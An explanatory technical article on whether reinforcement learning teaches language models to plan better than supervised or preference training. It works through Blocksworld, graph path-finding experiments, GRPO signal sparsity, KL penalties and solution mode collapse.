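# Whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to plan better than direct training does

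## Plans, training methods and how they are compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on something narrower. There are two broad kinds of fine-tuning. In direct training, the model learns from existing outputs, either by reproducing example solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or by learning from pairs of solutions in which the better one is labeled (preference training). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the better-scored attempts more probable. Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It suits a comparison of the two kinds of training because a program can check a plan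 exactly and researchers can make the problems longer or less familiar.

### A plan in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is the standard toy problem of planning research. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and one hand moves them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the rules in plain English. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put the held block down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. It holds one block at a time, so it must be empty to pick up or unstack a block. A block must be clear, with nothing on top of it, before the hand can lift it or stack another block on it.

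Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table and the hand is empty. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

| Step | Action | What must hold first | What made it hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand empty, C clear, C on A | Starting arrangement |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | Step 1 |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand empty; B clear and on the table | Step 2; starting arrangement |
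| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C clear | Step 3; step 2 |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand empty; A clear; A on the table | Step 4; step 1; starting arrangement |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B clear | Step 5; step 4 |

Every action after the first depends on the result of an earlier one, sometimes from several steps before. For example, step 5 is legal only because step 1 took C off A. The order of the actions also matters, because a planner that puts A on B as soon as A is free cannot move B onto C while A is on top of it. A planner that starts by putting B on C leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. Planning programs of the early 1970s tended to finish one part of the goal before starting the next, and they had trouble with this arrangement. Researchers still call it the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it.

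Researchers write the rules of a planning problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that gives each action its preconditions (what must hold before it) and its effects (what it makes true or false). A program can then step through a proposed plan and accept or reject it. Blocksworld needs four short action definitions, which *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces in full.

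The checker accepts any valid plan, even if it is not the shortest. In one worked example in *PlanBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4 used six actions when four were enough, because it unnecessarily moved a red block off a blue one, and the checker counted the plan as correct. Most planning problems therefore have many correct answers, and the training methods differ in how they treat those that are not among the written examples.

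A task is compositional when its solution chains basic operations, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. An atomic skill is an operation that the model can carry out in isolation, such as working out what a single stacking move changes, and the compositional depth is the number of operations in the chain. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways and ten blocks in more than 58 million, so no training set covers every arrangement. A model that handles each move perfectly may still fail to chain six of them, often because it loses track of where the blocks are.

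### The training objectives

Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for an output, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $y$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows that the usual methods all change the weights in the same basic way:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, w(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

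Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient term makes $y$ more probable. The number $w$ sets how far they move, and a negative $w$ makes $y$ less probable. The methods differ in where $y$ and $w$ come from.

In supervised fine-tuning a person, a planning program or another model wrote $y$, and $w$ is always 1. As a loss, a quantity that training pushes down, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

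where $D$ is the set of examples. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. A token of the example to which the model gave probability one half costs 0.69, and one at 99% costs 0.01. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the example plan lowers everything else, other valid plans included. There is a further weakness, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, trace to older work on imitation: the training examples contain only the situations that an expert gets into. When the model writes its own plan and makes one wrong move, it has to continue from a position unlike any it trained on, and errors compound.

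Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) keeps the supervised loss and changes the author. The model samples several attempts at each problem, a checker throws out the wrong ones, and training proceeds on the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

So $w$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The basic version samples all attempts once, from the starting model. An online version samples again from the current model as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, for a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on two mathematics benchmarks, the online version performed about as well as the basic one early in training and clearly better later, once the current model had become different from the starting model.

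RL fine-tuning maximises the expected reward of the model's own attempts. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward, for instance 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise, the objective and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL word for the model's distribution over outputs). When the reward is 0 or 1, it is the same as online RFT, so the two families are more alike than their names suggest. In practice, RL methods also subtract a baseline from the reward, roughly what the model usually gets on this problem. The difference is the advantage, $A$. An attempt that does worse than usual then has a negative weight, so the model learns from its failures as well as its successes.

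Jiang and colleagues point out that, conversely, SFT is formally a kind of RL in which only the example output receives a reward, and that reward is divided by the model's probability of producing the output. This scaling lets SFT teach a plan that the model would almost never have produced, whereas the policy gradient provides no learning signal until the model happens to produce a successful one.

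Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two common RL methods for language models, limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. For each token it takes the ratio $\rho$ of the current probability to the probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

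The clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. To estimate $A$, PPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the expected reward and is usually about as large as the model.

### The KL penalty, and preference training as a shortcut

Most RL runs add a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which they started:

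$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero while the model is unchanged. An output that has become ten times as probable contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, which keeps training stable and makes it harder for the model to exploit flaws in a learned reward.

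It also ties the result to the starting point, and the size of that effect follows from a formula that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive on the way to something else. The best policy under the penalty is the reference model with each output reweighted:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid plan and $\beta$ is 0.5, a deliberately strong penalty. Training then multiplies the odds of a valid plan by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A model that starts with a 10% success rate ends at 45%, while one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.7%, however long the training runs. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a study of RL for mathematical reasoning, drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

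Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the usual form of preference training, comes from turning the same formula around. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the policy: $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the problem. A standard model of preferences puts the probability that output $y^+$ beats output $y^-$ at $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The unknown term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a loss that needs neither a reward model nor any sampling during training:

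$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents its method as preference learning without reinforcement learning. For planning, a checker can supply the preference pairs, each made up of a valid and an invalid plan for the same problem.

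The DPO loss depends on how the probability of the valid plan changes relative to that of the invalid one, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the model writes valid plans more often. For example, let $\beta = 1$. At the start both ratios are 1, and the model's implied probability that the valid plan wins is one half. This rises to four fifths if the valid plan becomes twice as probable and the invalid one half as probable. It also rises to four fifths if the valid plan becomes half as probable and the invalid one an eighth as probable.

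### GRPO, and what happens when success is rare

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, saves the cost of PPO's critic. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, with the KL penalty as a separate term. DeepSeek used groups of 64. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, and the good moves in a failed plan are treated the same as the bad one. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, and each token receives the sum of the scores from its own step onward, so a bad fifth move doesn't count against the sixth.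 In the 1.3-billion-parameter experiments, GRPO beat online RFT, and the process reward beat the outcome reward.

Suppose the model attempts the three-block problem four times and one plan works. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training strongly raises the probability of the working plan and slightly lowers that of the other three. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Only the KL penalty then affects the model, moving it back towards where it began.

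Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general version for right-or-wrong rewards. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, the update equals the average gradient of the correct attempts minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This factor is largest when half the attempts are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts get the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

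For hard problems, the chance that a group gives no signal is close to one. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, a group of 64 contains a correct attempt only about 6% of the time, so the trainer needs about sixteen groups, or a thousand attempts, to see one success. That success has an advantage of 7.9, against −0.13 for each of the 63 failures, so one lucky attempt largely determines the update. At a 5% success rate, 96% of groups contain a success. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that at a group size of 8, about 44% of the problems would give no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help when the model never succeeds. Learning from those problems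 takes a better starting model, easier problems first, or a dense reward, which gives partial credit to many attempts, instead of a sparse one that is nearly always zero.

### Tests of generalisation and pass@k

The least demanding test uses new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) trained language models to write plans, using 4,000 problems per domain with plans of 3 to 16 actions. It tested them on 200 unseen problems per domain in four groups, one of which kept the training mix of plan lengths. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that deliberately differ from the training problems in some way.

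Test problems most often differ from training problems in length, with models trained on short plans and tested on long ones. Some decline is expected even if a model is equally accurate at every step. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time completes 86% of three-action plans, 44% of sixteen-action plans and 21% of thirty-action plans. Only a steeper drop than this suggests that the model learned something specific to short plans. A test on unseen combinations uses familiar skills together in ways that the training data left out. A test on unseen domains changes the actions themselves, for instance from stacking blocks to delivering packages. *PlanBench* adds an intermediate test, which keeps the logic of Blocksworld but replaces the words with misleading ones or random strings. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so a model whose score collapses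 was relying on the familiar words.

Scores usually report how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k instead gives the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on single attempts, but with eight attempts the first reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@k thus measures what a model could achieve if something picked out the correct attempt. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL raised the accuracy of a majority vote among samples but did not change pass@k, which was early evidence in the dispute over whether RL creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

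### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The present debate goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a street-navigation task, then tested it under changed rules. From the same starting model and with equal compute, RL raised per-step accuracy on text-only navigation under the changed rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further SFT cut it to 1.3%.

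What such a result shows depends on what else differed between the methods. Both should train on the same problems, but even then their data differ because SFT typically uses one written solution per problem and RL uses dozens of attempts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap between RL and SFT largely to data and tries to narrow it by filtering the supervised examples. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs has matched or beaten RL in some settings.

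Access to a checker is a second source of information, and in many comparisons only the RL side has it. DPO on checker-made pairs and RFT are the natural controls because they use the same verdicts without the rest of the RL method. In the work of Chu and colleagues, the checker scored each answer and also returned a message, and the model could then revise its answer. On the text version of the card game, the gain under changed rules was 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten, at the same compute. RL's advantage on that task was modest, and much of it came through the feedback loop.

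Comparing SFT and RL at equal compute can penalise SFT, which may reach its best score early and then get worse. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, ran the text card game again on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Under the changed rules, its success rate peaked at 17.5% partway through SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end. RL from that final point raised it to 15.4%, so RL beats the finished SFT model but loses to the SFT model stopped at its peak. That peak somewhat overstates SFT's performance, because Jin and colleagues chose the stopping point by its score on the same test. A careful study would use a separate set of problems to decide when to stop each method. The starting model also needs to be chosen with care. Chu and colleagues found that RL without any prior SFT failed in every run on the text card game, because the untuned model rambled and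 the checker could extract no answer to reward.

The form of the output can also affect the comparison. The example plans in *PlanBench* list only actions. A model can instead write out its reasoning first, noting after each move which blocks are clear and what the hand holds, and for a six-step plan much of the planning happens in those notes. If the RL model writes such notes and the supervised examples contain only actions, a gap in performance may come from the notes, regardless of which training method produced them.

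## Finding a path through a graph

Planning in Blocksworld can be described as finding a path through a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges). Each node is an arrangement of the blocks, and an edge leads from one arrangement to another if a single move turns the first into the second. A valid plan is a path along the edges from the starting arrangement to the goal. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find paths in graphs like this, and proved what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and two kinds of RL converge to. Their setting is simple enough to show why the methods converge to different solutions, but it leaves out much of what makes planning hard for ordinary language models.

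### The task and the models

The main graph has 100 nodes, and each possible edge is present with probability 0.15. Every node is a single token. A training example lists the start, the target and then the full path, so a path from s to t through a, b and c becomes the sequence "s t s a b c t", followed by an end marker. At test time the model receives only the start and the target. Its answer is correct if every step follows an edge and the path ends at the target.

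Wang and colleagues used about 20% of the pairs of nodes connected by a path for training, and generated ten paths by random walk for each training pair. Their model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer and one attention head (the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one). They trained a base model with SFT on the random-walk paths, then compared three ways of continuing from it: more SFT on the same paths, policy gradient, and Q-learning, an older RL method that developers rarely use for language models. In the main experiment, the RL methods used the same training pairs, so no method trained on a test pair.

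A second graph comes from Blocksworld with four blocks, which has 73 arrangements: 24 single towers, 24 with a stack of three and one loose block, 12 with two stacks of two, 12 with one stack of two and two loose blocks, and one with everything on the table.

### What supervised training learns

An example graph has six nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, A→F, B→D, C→D and D→E. Node F is a dead end. Suppose the training data contain ten paths from A to D, eight through B and two through C, plus ten copies of the one-step path from A to F and ten of the one from D to E.

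Wang and colleagues assume that the model's prediction of the next node depends only on the target and on the node the path has reached. The SFT loss then breaks up into separate problems, one for each combination of target $t$ and current node $u$. If $N_{t,u,k}$ is the number of times that training paths to $t$ go from $u$ to $k$, the trained model goes to $k$ with probability

$$P(k \mid t,u) = \frac{N_{t,u,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{t,u,k'}}$$

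For the example this gives:

| Target | Current node | Next node | Count | Probability after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | B | 8 | 0.8 |
| D | A | C | 2 | 0.2 |
| F | A | F | 10 | 1 |
| E | D | E | 10 | 1 |
| E | A | B, C or F | 0 | Undetermined |

B and C are equally good routes to D, but the model ends up choosing B four times as often because B appears four times as often in the examples. Matching that 8-to-2 split gives an average loss of 0.50 at that step, while an even split gives 0.69. Training also pushes the probability of a correct route towards zero if the random walks happened to miss it. For example, if the graph also had a route A→G→D that appeared in no example, giving G a probability of 10% would raise the loss by 0.11.

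The bottom row is the one that matters for planning. No training path to E passes through A, so the loss is the same whatever the model does there, and its behavior depends on how the network happens to generalise. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which shares six authors with this paper, had already shown this for a simplified one-layer transformer. That transformer scores each candidate next node by adding two learned terms. One depends on the current node and encodes which edges appeared in the training paths. The other depends on the target and encodes which nodes appeared on training paths to that target, not counting the starting node.

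When this network is asked for a path from A to E, the first term favours B, C and F, which all followed A in the examples. The second favours only E, since every training path to E began at D and had nothing in between. Neither term separates B from the dead end F, and the model may well jump straight from A to E, although no edge connects them. A person looking at the examples would join A→B→D to D→E to get a valid path.

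The *ALPINE* experiments sorted test pairs of start and target nodes by how far they were from the training data. In the easiest cases, the start or one of its neighbors had already appeared on a training path to the target. Harder cases required the model to join segments from separate paths. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of over 90% for the easiest cases and about 60% for pairs one step harder. The gap persisted in networks with six layers and six heads.

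Ordinary SFT's failure to join path segments is mostly a limit of its next-token loss, not of direct training in general. Zhong and colleagues kept the supervised examples but trained the model to predict the node after next as well as the next one, with an extra layer that learns which nodes are neighbors. If a path to the target goes from B to D, and the model already knows that D leads to the target, the two-step loss also credits B as a step toward the target. This improved path-finding on synthetic graphs and on Blocksworld, though the model may learn some edges that don't exist. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an 8-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that solved every test problem on a star-shaped graph when trained to predict three tokens ahead, while the same network trained only on the next token did not.

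Training with the ordinary loss can teach a model more than co-occurrence counts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), transformers that had stored a branching graph in their weights found paths to held-out endpoints more often than chance. The theorem of Wang and colleagues gives an exact result only for combinations that appear in the training data. For other combinations, the outcome depends on the network and the graph.

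### Where policy gradient gets its advantage

Wang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, policy gradient with a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty has the same loss as SFT on the model's own correct attempts, as in online rejection fine-tuning. Any advantage this form of policy gradient has over SFT must therefore come from the examples it trains on.

The training examples differ because the model sometimes samples a route that the random walks missed, and if the checker accepts it, that route is added to the counts. In the small graph, sampling A→G→D by chance would give G its first positive count. Longer paths should help more, because the network learns that every node along the way leads to the target and can use this for starting points it has never trained on.

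The model learns to avoid mistakes even though failed attempts carry no weight in training. A wrong step never appears in a correct path, so each update that raises the score of a correct step lowers the scores of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the score of every wrong step keeps falling and that the probability of an invalid path on the training pairs goes to zero.

The experiments are consistent with this. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and stayed there. On the test pairs, every policy gradient run improved on the base model, while continued SFT got steadily worse.

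Continued SFT is a weak baseline, however, because it keeps training on the same ten paths per pair well after that stops helping. If exploration works by adding correct paths, the obvious control is a supervised model trained on fresh random-walk paths or on the correct paths that the RL run found. Wang and colleagues did not include such a model, which by the equivalence theorem would learn by the same rule. Their result is good evidence that new correct paths help a model plan between unseen pairs, but much weaker evidence that RL is the only way to get those paths. Generating them by RL also requires a checker that knows every edge of the graph, and a short program with that knowledge could write as many training paths as needed.

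### Why the outputs narrow to one path

Policy gradient has a side effect that continues after the model has stopped making mistakes. Suppose that at node A, with target D, the model now chooses only between B and C. Both are correct, so every attempt earns a reward of 1. If the model chooses $k$ with probability $q_k$, and $N_k$ of $N$ attempts went to $k$, the update to the score $f_k$ is

$$f_k \leftarrow f_k + \eta\,(N_k - q_k N)$$

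where $\eta$ is the step size. On average $N_k$ equals $q_k N$, so the expected change is zero. A particular batch is rarely average, though. Start at 50/50 with a single attempt and a deliberately large step size of 1. If the attempt goes through B, the score of B rises by 0.5 and that of C falls by 0.5, which moves the probabilities to 73/27. If it goes through C, they move to 27/73. The average over the two outcomes is still 50/50, but in both cases the model has become lopsided.

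Wang and colleagues measure the lopsidedness by the KL divergence of the model's choices from an even split. For two correct options it is

$$\text{KL} = \tfrac12 \log\frac{0.5}{q_B} + \tfrac12 \log\frac{0.5}{q_C}$$

For (0.5, 0.5), both logarithms are zero, so the divergence is zero. For (0.8, 0.2), it is $\tfrac12(-0.470) + \tfrac12(0.916) = 0.223$. In the example with the large step, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.120 after one update, and its expected value after the next is 0.205. Their theorem states that once only correct options remain, the expected divergence never falls from one update to the next. This is because the scores stay the same on average and the divergence is a convex function of them, so random changes in the scores raise it on average.

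The model could in principle drift back, but once the split is 99/1 it samples C only about once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt through B changes the scores by only a hundredth of the step size. In a similar process, which population geneticists call genetic drift, one of two equally useful gene variants takes over a small population by chance.

In the experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per pair and counted the distinct correct paths. The count fell throughout training until the model produced a single path for each pair. Losing this variety also hurt performance on new problems, as test accuracy declined when training continued past that point. A plausible reason is that once the model stops taking a route, training no longer reinforces the edges along it, which the model needs for other pairs.

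The theorem covers a raw 0-or-1 reward, which is not quite what current methods use. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds, so this kind of drift stops, and the collapse that Wang and colleagues prove at perfect accuracy does not carry over directly. They also show that PPO without clipping has the same gradient as plain policy gradient, but their PPO loss uses the raw reward where PPO normally uses an advantage.

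A second effect does carry over, and it follows from a gradient formula in the paper's appendix. Without a KL penalty, the expected update to the score of option $k$ is proportional to $q_k(p_k - \bar p)$, where $q_k$ is the probability that the model chooses $k$, $p_k$ is the chance that $k$ leads to a valid path, and $\bar p$ is the average of this chance over the model's choices. If the model goes to B 50% of the time, to C 20% of the time and to the dead end F 30% of the time, and B and C always lead to a valid path, then $\bar p$ is 0.7. The update is proportional to $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ for B, 0.06 for C and −0.21 for F. B gains on C, although both are always right, because the model already chose B more often. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update, which fades only as accuracy approaches 100%.

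The same narrowing occurs in much larger models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, G. and Henderson (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on tasks with several correct solutions. Accuracy improved, but a single solution came to dominate the output. They also found that frontier models were already highly concentrated on a few solutions. To counter the narrowing, they stored one verified example of each solution the model had discovered and trained on all of them equally, which raised both accuracy and variety.

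There is less agreement about the cause:

- *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) blames variance that accumulates over a long run, which is close to the drift described above.
- *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points to an objective that is indifferent to how the model divides its probability among correct answers.
- *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that RL amplifies imbalances which the base model already had, as in the example with B and C.

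These explanations can all be true at once, because an objective that doesn't reward variety does nothing to stop noise or one path's initial advantage from reducing it. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which direct training, in the form of preference training with DPO, also reduces variety, though in a different way from GRPO.

### The KL penalty and its cost

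The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues apply it to each step of the path and show that training then settles at a reweighted base model, as it does for whole outputs:

$$q_k \;\propto\; q_k^{\text{base}}\; e^{\,p_k/\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty. (A node whose probability has fallen to exactly zero can also stay there.) If B and C both always lead to valid paths, their exponential factors are equal and cancel. The 0.8 and 0.2 that the base model took from its training examples then survive unchanged, however weak the penalty. So the penalty preserves whatever variety the base model had but cannot produce an even split.

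The drawback is again that a strong penalty limits how much a poor base model can improve. If the only valid next node starts with a probability of 1%, it ends at 7% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and at 99.6% with $\lambda = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in base model quality explain why other researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the penalty.

In the experiments, a larger $\lambda$ produced more distinct correct paths and lowered accuracy on the training pairs. It also kept test accuracy closer to the base model's, which prevented the late decline but limited the gains.

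A further experiment shows the same trade-off more sharply. After SFT, Wang and colleagues divided all the reachable pairs again, so that RL covered some pairs that SFT had not and skipped some that it had. Policy gradient learned the new pairs much better with no penalty or a penalty of 0.0001 than with a strong one. Without any penalty, though, it kept forgetting the pairs that only SFT had covered. On pairs absent from both stages, an overly strong penalty limited the improvement. The team judged 0.0001 to be the best balance overall. This fits the formula, because at such a small $\lambda$ the factor $e^{p_k/\lambda}$ is enormous for valid steps, so the penalty barely protects wrong ones. It still keeps equally valid steps near their original proportions.

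### Q-learning with an outcome reward and a process reward

Q-learning does not adjust probabilities directly. It estimates a value for every possible step, meaning the reward that the step will eventually lead to, and then takes a step with the highest value. Wang and colleagues use the model's raw output scores as these values. For target $t$, current node $u$ and next node $k$, training pulls the value towards

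$$Q(t,u,k) = r + \max_{k'} Q(t,k,k')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for this step, and the second part is the value of the best step from $k$ onwards. The chain ends at the target.

With an outcome reward, $r$ is 1 only when the path reaches the target and every step is legal. Consider the path A→D→E in the small graph, with target E. There is no edge from A to D, so the path is invalid and gets no reward. Q-learning assigns that missing reward to the last step, D→E, even though that step is legal. The illegal step A→D gets the best value available from D, just as a legal step into D would. Because the illegal step itself is not penalized, the best available value becomes the same from every node, and all the steps that do not end at the target converge to the same value. The model then has no basis for choosing among them. In the experiment, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both the training and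 the test pairs.

The process reward gives +1 for arriving at the target and −1 for any step without an edge, and it does not check the path as a whole. Now the blame falls on the illegal step itself. For target E in the small graph, the values converge to:

| Step | Is there an edge? | Can the next node reach E? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A→F | Yes | No | 0 |
| A→D | No | Yes | 0 |
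| B→F | No | No | −1 |

Wang and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that in the simplified two-term network, when the graph has no loops, the current-node term comes to hold the full list of edges, and the target term comes to hold the full list of which nodes can reach which. SFT learned only the part of the second list that appeared in its examples. The value of every valid next step converges to 1, so the method does not favour one correct route over another.

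The proof holds only if every combination of target, current node and next node keeps recurring during training. Choosing a random node some of the time guarantees this, but a graph with 100 nodes has a million combinations.

On the main graph, Q-learning with the process reward matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did significantly better on the test pairs. It did about as well when it learned from the base model's paths as when it learned from its own. This is useful in practice because the copy of a model that generates attempts often differs slightly from the copy in training. In the experiment with newly added pairs, Q-learning learned more slowly, perhaps because the starting model often failed on them.

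The comparison between Q-learning and policy gradient is uneven because the two methods received different rewards. The reward for policy gradient depended only on whether the whole path was valid, while the process reward for Q-learning gave feedback on each step, and so directly on the edges of the graph. When both methods used the outcome reward, policy gradient improved and Q-learning collapsed. Wang and colleagues did not run policy gradient with the process reward, so Q-learning's better test accuracy could come from the richer reward as easily as from the method itself.

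The equal values also have a drawback. They are not probabilities, so the variety they offer is available only at a suitable sampling temperature. Say five of 100 nodes have value 1 and the other 95 have value 0. If the model treats these values as its usual scores and samples at the usual temperature, it picks one of the five only about one time in eight. At a tenth of that temperature, which makes the model favor higher scores more strongly, it picks one of the five more than 99.9% of the time.

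### How far the results reach

Blocksworld should connect the theory with real planning problems, but the evidence there is thinner. Wang and colleagues trained on every pair of arrangements and compared what the models had learned about the edges, which represent legal moves, but did not compare accuracy. SFT gave low weights to some legal moves that were rare in its 50,000 training paths. Policy gradient captured the moves better, and Q-learning recovered them almost completely. These results measure knowledge of the legal moves rather than planning, which SFT already did well. In the *ALPINE* experiments, supervised training on 80% of the pairs brought accuracy on the rest close to 100%, and no test pair required the model to join segments.

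The Q-learning values would be a poor guide in Blocksworld. Every move is reversible, so every arrangement can reach every other, and under the theorem every legal move has a value of 1 whether or not it brings the goal closer. This does no harm in a graph without loops, because a path that always stays within reach of the target must eventually arrive. In the four-block graph, however, a model that chose evenly among legal moves would wander. The 73 arrangements have 240 legal moves in total, and only one leads into any given four-block tower, so a random walk returns to that tower every 240 moves on average. Starting one move away, the walk takes 239 moves on average to reach the tower, although no four-block problem needs more than six. Making the model prefer shorter plans would require an addition such as a small penalty for each move.

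The central assumption, that the next step depends only on the target and the current node, holds up reasonably well in the experiments. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained with Q-learning placed more than 95% of their attention on the target. A two-layer version also attended mainly to the target and the current node. With continued SFT, attention drifted away from this pattern, which they link to overfitting and falling test accuracy. The formula for SFT is thus least accurate for the heavily overtrained models that did worst.

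The assumption is much stronger than it looks for an ordinary language model. In the graph task, each token stands for a whole arrangement of blocks, and the latest token is always the current arrangement. A model that writes a plan as a list of actions has to work out from those actions where the blocks now are, and can make tracking mistakes that never arise in the graph task. Using one token per arrangement also becomes impractical by about ten blocks, because there are too many arrangements.

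The model also learns one fixed graph and stores it in its weights. The experiments test it on new pairs of start and target in that same graph, so they measure generalisation to new pairs but not to unfamiliar domains. People who ask a chatbot to plan usually describe the problem in the prompt. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies a setting closer to this, in which the prompt lists the edges and the model writes out its search node by node before it has a path.

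Written reasoning may also change the explanation for RL's benefit. The small transformer here writes only the path, so it cannot explore a branch, notice a dead end and turn back. Tsilivis et al. (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse models that learn from a mix of short and long demonstrations. They prove that simple models trained this way can learn to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, a standard hard case, as long as the long demonstrations are not vanishingly rare. They saw the same effects in Llama models on mathematical reasoning. In their account, the important factor is that some of the training data shows the working at length, which cannot happen in a task where the answer is only a list of nodes.

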